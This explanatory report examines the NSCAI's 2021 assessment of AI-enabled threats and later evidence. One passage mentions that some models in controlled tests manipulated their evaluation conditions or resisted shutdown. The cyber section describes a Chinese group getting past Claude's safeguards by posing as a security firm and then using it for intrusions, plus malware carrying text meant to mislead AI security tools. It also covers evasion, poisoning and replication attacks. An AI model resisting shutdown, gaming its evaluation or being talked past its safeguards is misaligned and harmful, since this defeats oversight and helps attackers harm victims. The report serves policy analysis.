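# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's assessment of AI-enabled threats to the United States

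## The commission, its definition of a threat and its central argument

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, its job was to recommend to the President and Congress how to advance artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies to meet the country's security and defence needs. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce selected its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. The other commissioners came from technology companies, universities, and the defence and intelligence sectors.

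The commission started work in the spring of 2019, sent recommendations to Congress as it worked, and published its final report on March 1, 2021. Schmidt, Work and colleagues' *Final Report* (2021) is 756 pages long, with 16 chapters in two parts and "Blueprints for Action" that include draft laws and executive orders. Part I covers defence against AI-related threats and the government's own use of AI for security, and Part II covers the technology competition with China. In Chapter 1, the commissioners set out what they thought the country needed defending against. They begin by stating that the US government is not prepared to defend the country in the coming AI era.

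### What counts as a threat

The first footnote of NSCAI's chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* defines a threat as an adversary's capability that, paired with a vulnerability, can produce a harmful consequence. The commissioners took the idea from Terry Deibel's 2007 book on statecraft and added that threats differ in how serious, likely, imminent and tractable they are.

NotPetya, the malicious software that Russia released in 2017, is a simple example of a threat as the commission defines it. The capability was a program that spread by itself from machine to machine, the vulnerability was the mass of connected networks without adequate protection, and the consequence was billions of dollars of damage around the world. A threat in the commission's sense requires all three, and the same program would have been a nuisance on networks that could resist it. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*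 (January 2021) describes NotPetya as basic automated malware, so the case also shows how much harm was possible without AI.

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, uses the same components as the commission but names them differently. Its *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and threat as intent multiplied by capability. The commission's "threat" is therefore closer to the federation's "risk". The federation also warns against taking the multiplication literally, because attackers adapt to defences and the three terms do not vary independently.

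The commission named five threats that "already have been, or soon will be" developed and used against the United States:

- Foreign actors can use AI to write propaganda, profile the audience for it and push it through the ranking systems of online platforms.
- Adversaries can harvest personal data on Americans, by purchase or theft, and use AI to pick out individuals to track, manipulate or coerce.
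- Machine learning can make cyber attacks faster, stealthier, more automated and better fitted to their targets.
- Attackers can deceive, corrupt or copy AI systems themselves, which the commission called "adversarial AI".
- AI can speed up biotechnology, which might help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen and might hand a strategic advantage to China.

### The argument

The commission's argument amounts to four premises and a conclusion, although the commissioners did not number them. The first premise is that Americans are exposed through their digital technology, and because their society is open, they are more exposed than people in a closed one. They depend on digital systems at work and at home, and their phones, cars and household devices constantly produce data. An intruder could enter through any of these systems or devices, and the data can feed systems that single people out.

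The commission next described how states and other groups were already attacking the United States below the threshold of open war, through hacking, espionage, political and psychological warfare, and financial pressure. It conceded that adversaries do not need AI to break into networks, steal data or interfere in elections.

The third premise is that AI changes such attacks "in kind and in degree". The commission illustrates this mainly with propaganda. A twentieth-century campaign sent the same message to a million people, but an AI-enabled one could tailor the message to each person, using what the sender knows about their online life and emotional state.

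The fourth premise concerns speed, and the commissioners stated it most plainly outside Chapter 1. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, they wrote that human operators will not be able to keep up with AI-enabled cyber or disinformation attacks without help from AI-enabled machines. In the January draft, they wrote that AI would cut decision times from minutes to seconds. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) repeated the point to two House subcommittees on March 12 in *Joint Written Testimony*.

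The commission therefore concluded that the government must reorganise itself and field AI-enabled defences. Schmidt and Work made the strongest claim in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, writing that defence would be impossible without "ubiquitous AI capabilities and new warfighting paradigms".

### What was already happening in 2021

The phrase "already have been, or soon will be" combines a claim about what has happened with a prediction. Separating the two for each threat gives a less uniform picture than the chapter's opening suggests.

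| Threat | Reported as happening | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | Rival states use AI-powered malign information | Messages tailored to each recipient; manipulation that people cannot detect |
| Data harvesting | Theft of American records, as in the 2015 hack of the Office of Personnel Management | Adversaries merge stolen and purchased data and use AI to target individuals |
| Cyber attacks | Malware that changes its form is common; tools exist that find weaknesses and hide malware | Adversaries automate and optimise whole campaigns |
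| Attacks on AI systems | Attacks affect commercial machine-learning systems | Attacks reach AI wherever people rely on it, civilian or military |
| Biotechnology | China gathers genetic data on a large scale | A pathogen engineered to be lethal or to fit a genetic profile |

The commission reported hostile acts that involved AI for only two of the five threats, influence operations and attacks on AI systems. For each of the other three, it reported either an attack that needed no AI or a capability that nobody had yet used against the United States. Even its examples of influence operations were modest. The leading one in the draft was an allegation by Taiwanese officials that China had tested AI-powered disinformation during Taiwan's 2020 election.

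The report also describes the same threats as future in some parts and present in others. In their letter, Schmidt and Work wrote that states, criminals and terrorists *will* conduct AI-powered cyber attacks, while in the executive summary adversaries *are* using AI to enhance them. In the chapter, adversaries *will* combine commercial and stolen data to manipulate people, while in the executive summary they *are* harvesting data to build profiles for that purpose. An official who read only the summary would think that more had happened than the chapter supports. The commissioners conceded in the summary that AI-enabled attacks to date were limited, but called them "the tip of the iceberg", which implies a larger threat without measuring it.

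### Objections to the report

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University who has followed military computing since the 1980s, made the broadest objection. She told Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, that the commissioners had excluded the most fundamental questions from discussion. She listed six premises they took for granted, including that security comes from technological dominance, that the country is in an arms race with China, and that the remedy for any weakness in AI is more spending on AI. Much of this concerns the chapters about warfare and China, but two of her points apply to the argument about threats.

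Suchman objected that the commission predicted AI would accelerate conflict and then prescribed more AI, which accelerates it further. She called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and wanted agreements to slow things down instead. The commissioners' recommendations partly answer her, since they include talks with competitors about AI and crisis stability, and commitments from Russia and China that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But the commissioners judged a global ban on autonomous weapons neither feasible nor in American interests. Her argument is plausible for weapons, which each side builds because the other does. It is much less plausible for the attacks in Chapter 1, because a criminal group that automates its break-ins will not slow down if its victims do.

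Her point about spending is harder to dismiss, at least for attacks on AI systems. NSCAI found that protection had been an afterthought in nearly all of these systems, yet it urged the government to adopt far more of them. It recommended a national framework for protecting AI and the use of red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Its recommendations on this threat did not include keeping AI out of places where nobody could yet secure it. In the draft, the commissioners did call some AI systems "narrow and brittle" and ask for rigorous testing of all of them, but they were cautious only about how to adopt AI and did not question the decision to adopt it.

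Suchman also described AI as data analytics under a mystifying name, but that description looks less accurate now. A Google system won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, a group of experts and forecasters had put the chance of an AI system doing so at 8.6 percent or less, as Egan, Michaels and Withers recount in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security.

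Other critics accused the commission of trading on fear. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* warned Congress against the commission's "alarmist reasoning" and compared its warnings about China to Cold War claims of a weapons gap. In Salon's *Big Tech is fueling an AI "arms race"*, Jim Naureckas, editor of the media watchdog Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting, said much the same of the military industry as a whole. The commission did use alarming phrases, such as "a gathering storm", "an invitation to disaster" and, in the draft, "weapons of mass influence". But it also acknowledged that adversaries can manage without AI, which alarmists do not usually admit. Both articles focus on China, military budgets and autonomous weapons, and barely discuss the five threats. Events since 2021 provide some evidence of whether the commission exaggerated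 those threats.

A more specific complaint concerns the commission's ties to industry. WNKY reported in *AI panel urges US to boost tech skills amid China's rise* that executives then working at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon sat on the commission. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google over its plan for a censored search engine in China, told Salon that nobody should be surprised when a commission "packed with tech billionaires" asks for more federal funding of their industry. He pointed out that Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon had all won cloud-computing awards from the CIA, and that Schmidt remained a major shareholder in Google's parent company.

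Some of these interests are directly relevant to Chapter 1. The commission recommended more money for research on detecting synthetic media at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. One commissioner, William Mark, was a vice president of SRI International, which according to Salon held DARPA contracts for recognising deepfakes. The commission also cited a Microsoft security blog for its statement that attacks on commercial AI systems were already happening, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was a commissioner. These ties don't make the recommendation or the claim wrong, but they are a reason to want a second source for each.

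NSCAI cited its openness in its defence, counting five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released under freedom-of-information requests, and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. This answers a charge of secrecy but not one of self-interest, since people can argue for their own industry in public. The recommendations are better evidence on self-interest, and they are mixed. The commissioners wanted to limit hostile foreigners' ability to buy Americans' data on the open market, which no advertising company would have asked for. But they left the collection of that data largely alone and credited its broad circulation with driving innovation.

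### Whether the remedies follow from the threat

Much of what the commission proposed would make sense even if AI did nothing to change these attacks. Congress had authorised a centre to counter foreign influence operations in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, before the commission recommended building on it. The proposal for a joint cyber operations centre came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a separate body that reported in March 2020. Keeping personal data for less time and screening foreign investors more closely are sensible precautions against ordinary spies. Fewer of the measures depend on AI: detecting synthetic media, training AI systems to spot intruders on government networks, and protecting the government's own AI.

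The claim that AI transforms the threat therefore supports much of the list less than it seems to. It still offers some support, because if risk is a product, as in the federation's formula, closing a vulnerability averts more harm when attackers are more capable. If AI doubles what attackers can do, halving the vulnerability removes twice as much risk as before. AI can then be a reason to fix old vulnerabilities sooner and more thoroughly, even though they needed fixing anyway. This conclusion is weaker than the commission's rhetoric, but probably sounder.

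The argument that fast attacks require AI-enabled defence applies to fewer threats than the commissioners suggested. It fits an intrusion that unfolds in seconds, but not obviously a pathogen that spreads over days and weeks, or a foreign service that bought location data last year. Even in computer security, the best defence against many attacks is to repair the weakness beforehand, which does not require reacting faster than the attack. The commissioners recognised this in the chapter, where they wrote that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure". That statement is in some tension with the letter's call for AI everywhere.

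Five years later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that AI mostly changes attacks in degree rather than in kind, describing it as primarily a "capability multiplier" that strengthens existing tools of coercion. Attacks on AI systems are the clear exception, because they had no target until people began to rely on such systems.

### Two later assessments

The federation also asks whether an AI system could itself be an adversary, a possibility the commission's definition leaves out. Under the footnote's definition, a threat must involve an adversary, which in 2021 meant a state, a criminal or a terrorist. The concern is that a capable system with a broad goal might take harmful intermediate steps because they help with almost any goal, and that its operators might be unable to stop it. In controlled tests, some models have manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted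 shutdown. Critics reply that the tests were artificial and sometimes invited the behaviour, and the federation treats the question as open. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work. The commission discussed unpredictable AI mainly as an obstacle to adoption, because leaders would not buy it and operators would not use it.

The chapter opens by claiming that the government is unprepared. Egan and colleagues reached a similar verdict in November 2025, finding the federal government "playing catch-up". The problem in 2021 was that the government was too slow to buy and use AI, whereas by 2025 it was that knowledge of what the most advanced systems could do was concentrated in a handful of companies, which had neither the security expertise nor the commercial incentive to manage the risks for the country. Egan and colleagues name three capacities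 that the government needs to strengthen: awareness of emerging risks, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness to contain an incident. They want more money and a lead role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, as well as legal protection for whistleblowers and regular emergency exercises with the companies. Schmidt and Work had asked industry to be a committed partner, but Egan and colleagues also want the government to plan how it would compel developers to share information and test for dangerous capabilities if voluntary arrangements fail.

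## Influence operations and the targeting of individuals

The commission listed influence operations and data harvesting as separate threats, but its main forecast about propaganda depends on the harvested data.

### Message, audience and medium

NSCAI identified three ways AI strengthens propaganda, which it called message, audience and medium. AI can fake text and recordings that people can barely tell from real ones, profile the people who will receive them, and spread them through platforms' ranking algorithms.

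In 2021, influence operations spread mostly through social media feeds. People now also ask chatbots for information. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a 2025 commentary, Russia was stepping up efforts to get state propaganda into the data that chatbots draw on. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported a similar concern that a false story may look more legitimate in AI-assisted search because a chatbot has repeated it.

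An AI model could now write the million individualised messages that the commission forecast for about $1,800, or less than a fifth of a cent per message. Stamps for a million letters would cost several hundred thousand dollars. The estimate assumes that each message is 150 words long and that the model first reads a 600-word profile of the recipient. Developers charge by the token, which is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the model would read about 800 million tokens and write about 200 million. The prices are those of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

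A state could easily afford a model ten times as expensive. It is harder to keep fake accounts from being shut down, get people to read the messages, and learn enough about each recipient. Without that knowledge, a campaign can still produce a million different messages, but it has no basis for choosing who should get which.

### Why the commission cared about personal data

The commission wrote that "ad-tech" had become "natsec-tech", meaning that the tools advertisers use to find customers also help governments find targets. It feared that adversaries were collecting data on Americans for more than traditional espionage. It cited the 2015 hack of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency, in which intruders stole personnel and security-clearance records. In a footnote, it also cited the theft of records from Equifax, a credit reporting agency, for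 which the Justice Department charged members of China's military in 2020.

A stolen clearance file can identify someone with access to secrets and describe their relatives and debts. Location data bought from a commercial broker can show where the same person sleeps and whom they visit. AI is useful for matching millions of such records and picking out the few people worth approaching, though stealing or buying the data does not require it.

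The commission mentioned manipulation and coercion together, but they are different dangers. A foreign intelligence service gains from blackmailing one official even if no propaganda campaign has ever changed a vote. Personal data is therefore still worth protecting even if tailored propaganda turns out to be weak.

### Evidence that adversaries use it

AI can clearly produce this kind of content. Whether adversaries use it and whether it changes anyone's mind are separate questions.

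The most detailed evidence of use comes from 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found the documents, and the New York Times first reported on them in August 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy publicly offers to gather data and analyse public sentiment. In the documents, it claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government and target individual internet users, according to the Times report, which the AI Incident Database reprinted. Its "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates online personas, according to Lawfare's summary of a discussion with the researchers. These capabilities closely resemble what the commission described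 under message and audience.

GoLaxy had also built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, DiMolfetta reported in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*. The campaigns that the researchers describe were aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the profiles alone do not show that GoLaxy ran one against Americans. Even for the campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says only that the company "apparently deployed" them. Much of the material is GoLaxy's description of its own product, and a company that wants government business has reason to exaggerate. Benson told The Record that he was "very skeptical" when he first saw the files.

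GoLaxy's relationship with the Chinese state is not entirely clear either. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and the documents indicate that it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. But Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. The lack of confirmation may matter less than it seems to, because the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes an industry of for-profit Chinese firms that carry out censorship, surveillance and propaganda for the state. Despite their limits, the documents are much better evidence than what the commission relied on in its draft, which was an allegation by Taiwanese officials.

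Evidence about American elections is less specific. In September 2024, US intelligence officials said that Russia was producing more AI content about the presidential election than any other foreign actor. According to Michigan Public (2024), one of them called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". The official meant that AI had made an old activity easier, which is a more modest claim than the commission's.

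By October 2026, concern had shifted from the use of AI to write propaganda to its use in planning campaigns. Drozdiak reported that US adversaries had used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad. Officials feared the same tactics would be used in the November midterms, though it was unclear whether anyone was using them there. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the tools could help foreign actors choose audiences and work out how to make their interference more effective.

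Warner and Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, also described a new classified assessment to reporters that month. They said that Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and voters' confidence, and that China, Iran and North Korea were running influence efforts too. Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that no country appeared to be trying to hack election systems or change votes. Both men are Democrats and the assessment is secret, but Drozdiak's anonymous sources also named Russia as the most aggressive of the three countries they discussed.

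### Evidence that it changes minds

It is very hard to tell whether a foreign influence campaign has ever swung an election. James Lindsay explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that too many things affect how people vote to isolate the effect of one campaign. Official investigations have therefore concentrated on how common these campaigns are and how they work.

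Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random to different messages. Their results suggest that AI conversations may be a greater threat than the mass-produced messages that worried the commission. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger language models bring diminishing returns in persuasiveness when they write a single political message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) shows that AI now persuades people better than human experts do in written conversation. One plausible reason is that a system in conversation can answer a person's actual objection, while the writer of a message has to guess it.

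Tailoring messages to individuals only helps if people differ in what persuades them. Suppose one message shifts half an audience by four points and leaves the other half unmoved, while a second message shifts only the other half, also by four points. Sending either message to everyone produces an average shift of two points, and matching each person to the right message produces four. But if both messages shift everyone by two points, matching adds nothing, however much the sender knows about each person.

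Matching messages to their recipients seems to add little or nothing in ordinary political advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments and found small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. This counts against the forecast of individualised messages, though not decisively, since a system with much richer data might find differences between people that those experiments missed.

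Experiments also tend to overstate real-world effects, because participants have agreed to pay attention, unlike voters scrolling through a feed. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* considers it unlikely that deepfakes will meaningfully affect election results. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, however, told The Record in *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* that the concern was less about a presidential election than about single congressional districts and states, where foreign actors "can have significant influence". He offered no measurement, but his concern is reasonable, since a few hundred votes can decide a House race and no survey would detect a shift that small.

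Himes described Russian messages about voting machines and untrustworthy institutions, which he thought were meant to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy". Such a campaign can succeed without changing which candidate anyone supports, so experiments on political opinions would not capture its effect.

### Detection, provenance and data protection

The commission wanted DARPA to research ways to detect synthetic media, trace AI-made propaganda to its source and disrupt it. DARPA already had two programmes on faked media, Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics. But the commission thought provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed, would be more robust. A detector relies on flaws in a fake, and better generators leave fewer of them. A provenance system instead helps people verify genuine recordings. The publisher signs the file cryptographically,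 editing tools record each change, and a fragile watermark breaks if somebody alters the content in an unexpected way. The commission asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead a task force on provenance standards.

Companies have since built much of the technology. Adobe, Microsoft and others founded a coalition in 2021 that publishes an open standard, C2PA, and some camera makers and AI developers attach its records to their images. Adoption is still patchy, and platforms have often removed the records from files that users upload. Because so much genuine media still has no record, viewers can infer very little from a missing one.

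Even if provenance were universally adopted, it would address only part of the threat. It makes trusted sources harder to impersonate, which is the benefit the commission claimed for it, but it would not stop a persona of the kind GoLaxy describes, which can post original text under an invented name.

The commission asked the government to treat its citizens' information as a national security asset, including by anonymising government databases where possible, testing the government's AI systems for privacy leaks, and limiting what data hostile foreigners could buy. The Justice Department acted on the last point with a rule, in effect since 2025, that restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran. The data can still be stolen, because American companies can gather it and trade it among themselves, which keeps it in databases that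 a foreign intelligence service could break into.

Lawmakers have been reluctant to restrict that domestic trade even where it exposes American spies. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed barring intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. The amendment failed nine to eight, along party lines, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Wyden wrote that the previous year's bill had contained such a provision, which would have stopped companies from working for the intelligence agencies while selling the locations of the agencies' officers.

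### The rise and fall of the Foreign Malign Influence Center

The commission also wanted a 24-hour operations centre to lead the government's work against foreign propaganda. It proposed building this on the Foreign Malign Influence Response Center, which Congress had authorised in December 2019. The new centre would be part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organisations. The director did not activate the Response Center until September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024).

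Three months later Congress removed the word "Response" from the center's name. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* describes an office with a narrower role than the commission proposed. The office analyses intelligence and warns officials and Congress, but recommends responses only when the president or the director asks.

The Center's one operational role was to run the process for warning the public. A group from the intelligence agencies first judged whether the evidence was credible. Senior officials from several departments could then recommend a public warning, and the heads of the departments and agencies made the final decision. Before the 2024 election, the Center published regular updates and exposed a Russian video that purported to show ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania. Just Security credits this openness with helping both parties debunk the video quickly.

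On August 20, 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced a reorganisation of her office called ODNI 2.0. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* reports that the office had already shrunk from slightly under 2,000 employees to around 1,500 that year, and that she planned to cut another 200. She moved the core functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other parts of ODNI, mainly the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. She did the same with the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. The three centers dealt with foreign influence, biological threats and cyber threats, which are three of the five subjects in the commission's chapter.

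ODNI argued in a fact sheet that the National Intelligence Council already covered the work of all three centres. It added that global health was outside its mission and that many other bodies coordinated cyber issues. It expected to save $29 million a year on the biosecurity centre, $10 million on the cyber centre and at least $7 million on the influence centre. The influence centre's share is about 1 percent of the $700 million the whole reorganisation was supposed to save, so money was hardly the main reason for scaling back the centre.

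Other offices did monitor foreign influence, so the argument about duplication is reasonable in principle. But Congress had given the Center primary responsibility for combining all the intelligence on the subject. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) found that ODNI had since reassigned many of the intelligence center's duties to different offices, and described this as fragmentation.

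ODNI also accused the Center and its predecessors of helping the previous administration justify censorship. Its main example was contact with Twitter shortly before the company removed a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020. That was almost two years before the Center opened, and the fact sheet attributes the contact to a predecessor office. Just Security replied that the Center never recommended censoring particular sources or told people what to believe.

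Members of Congress had already made similar complaints about censorship by the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda abroad. Congress let the center's authority lapse in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024).

The charge of political bias is weaker. ODNI traced the Center's election work to a 2017 assessment, which it called false, that Russia had tried to help Trump. But in 2024 the Center reported that Iran wanted to undermine Trump's campaign, which an office biased against him would be unlikely to publicise. Some critics shared the administration's stated concern about foreign influence. Lesser and Riofrio (2026), in *How the US Can Fight Foreign Malign Influence*, praised its new National Security Strategy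 for taking the problem more seriously than any previous strategy, and urged the administration to rebuild, on a non-partisan basis, the capabilities it had largely dismantled.

Under the statute, the director may terminate the Center only after December 31, 2028, and must first show Congress that other offices can and will do its work. ODNI wrote of "refocusing" the Center's functions rather than closing it. In December 2025, Congress used the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) to order the termination of the biosecurity centre and repeal the director's authority to create new intelligence centres. The intelligence part of that act has no section on terminating the influence centre or the cyber centre.

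Some of the Center's work continued in 2026. Gabbard appointed two officials to coordinate monitoring of election threats, and they told congressional aides that ODNI would keep the existing process for public warnings. Warner and Himes later reported better access to intelligence under her successor, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms, top intel lawmakers*). The agencies could evidently still assess what Russia and China were doing.

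Getting such warnings to election officials had become harder. The FBI had closed its task force on foreign influence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps state and local officials protect elections, had lost about a third of its staff. "Where's the distribution model to get it out to the local election officials?" Warner asked. Two days before the midterms, CNN reported, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that federal channels for warning local election officials were at their weakest since the 2016 vote (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

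Cooperation with technology companies had also weakened, according to sources interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In 2021, the commission had called that cooperation "ad hoc" and asked the government to build something more integrated.

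## AI used in cyber attacks, and attacks on AI systems

The commission treated attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems as separate threats. Russian government hackers carried out the first kind in 2025, when they used a language model to help steal documents from computers in Ukraine. An attack on an AI system doesn't require AI. In 2016, internet users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist abuse by sending it abusive messages. A Chinese state-sponsored group did both in 2025. It got past the safeguards of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by posing as a legitimate security company, and then used Claude to break into other organisations' networks.

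### The forecast and the malware statistic

NSCAI expected AI to make cyber attacks more tailored, automated, stealthy and large-scale, and to be useful in every phase of a campaign. It also expected malware that could change into thousands of forms once inside a computer. As evidence that AI tools could already find vulnerabilities and hide malware, the commissioners cited a review of software-testing research, a hacking tool that its author had posted online, and a demonstration by IBM researchers.

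The commissioners added that "such mutating polymorphic malware" already made up more than 90 percent of malicious executable files. Their source was a report by the security company Webroot (2018), which found that 94 percent of the malicious programs the company encountered were polymorphic. Webroot's discussion of polymorphism does not mention AI. Antivirus software traditionally recognised a malicious file by its fingerprint, so criminals automatically generated slightly different copies, which does not require AI. The share of polymorphic malware was also not rising. Webroot had put it at 97 percent two years earlier, according to *Malware Grows More Sophisticated, Polymorphic* (Eddy, 2016), and put it at 93 percent for 2018 (Webroot, 2019).

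The statistic also measures something different from what the commission described. Webroot inferred polymorphism largely from finding 93 percent of malware files on only one machine each. But a file can be unique because the criminal altered it before sending it, and it may never change after it arrives.

Counting files also exaggerates how common such attacks are. Suppose one criminal sends a different file to each of 1,000 victims, while nine others each send a single file to 1,000 victims. The first criminal causes a tenth of the infections but accounts for 99 percent of the distinct files (1,000 of 1,009).

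Four years after the commission described malware that uses AI to rewrite itself, such malware existed but was still experimental. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with new AI features. One, PROMPTFLUX, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software will not recognise it, and one version does this every hour. It was still in development, and Google judged that it could not yet compromise a device or network. Another was proof-of-concept ransomware. Google had seen the other three in real operations, where they used AI to write commands or search for passwords, or carried text meant to mislead AI security tools.

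A company can cut off malware that depends on its model, as Google did when it disabled the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. The Russian hackers' program used Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, through an online hosting service. If the hackers had run Qwen on their own machines, no company could have shut it off.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

The strongest evidence for the commission's broader forecast is a Chinese group's espionage operation that used very little new malware. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and describes it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

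People chose the targets and approved the major steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations a second, which no human team could match. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, and their main innovation was using AI to coordinate those tools.

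This fits the forecast on automation and scale, but less well on stealth, because the sustained activity eventually exposed the operation. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as when it reported stolen passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It did not name the victims, it could see only what its own model did, and it used the case to argue that defenders should adopt AI. Its account of Claude's errors is more credible because it is unflattering. But without knowing how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have breached, nobody can tell whether AI made the hackers more successful or only saved them work.

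### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The company said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were reacting more calmly than governments, and that some thought the alarm was overblown.

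The British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

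*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means writing a program that uses the flaw to gain access. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation. Its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Exploitation matters more to an attacker, who needs only one flaw that works.

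Restricting a model delays its misuse only until attackers have a comparable one. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

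### Evasion, poisoning and replication

The commission named three main ways to attack an AI system. One is evasion, in which the attacker changes an input so that a finished system misjudges it. For example, the attacker may look for a small change that makes the system give the input a different label. One of the malware families Google described carries text meant to mislead AI security tools, which is an attempt at evasion.

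Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the material a system learns from. In model replication, the attacker sends a system many questions and uses the answers to build a copy, without access to the original's code. The copy is valuable as stolen work, and a good one also lets the attacker practise evasion in private.

As evidence that organisations were unprepared, the commission reported that only three of 28 had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The figure comes from interviews by Microsoft employees, published in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). Three organisations said they secured these systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction counts the government bodies as lacking the tools, and the commission did the same. Excluding them raises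 the share with the right tools only from 11 to 12 percent.

The sample is a bigger limitation because it was small, left out startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. But 22 of the 28 organisations worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, which one would expect to be better protected than others. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of these attacks. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose the standard form of evasion.

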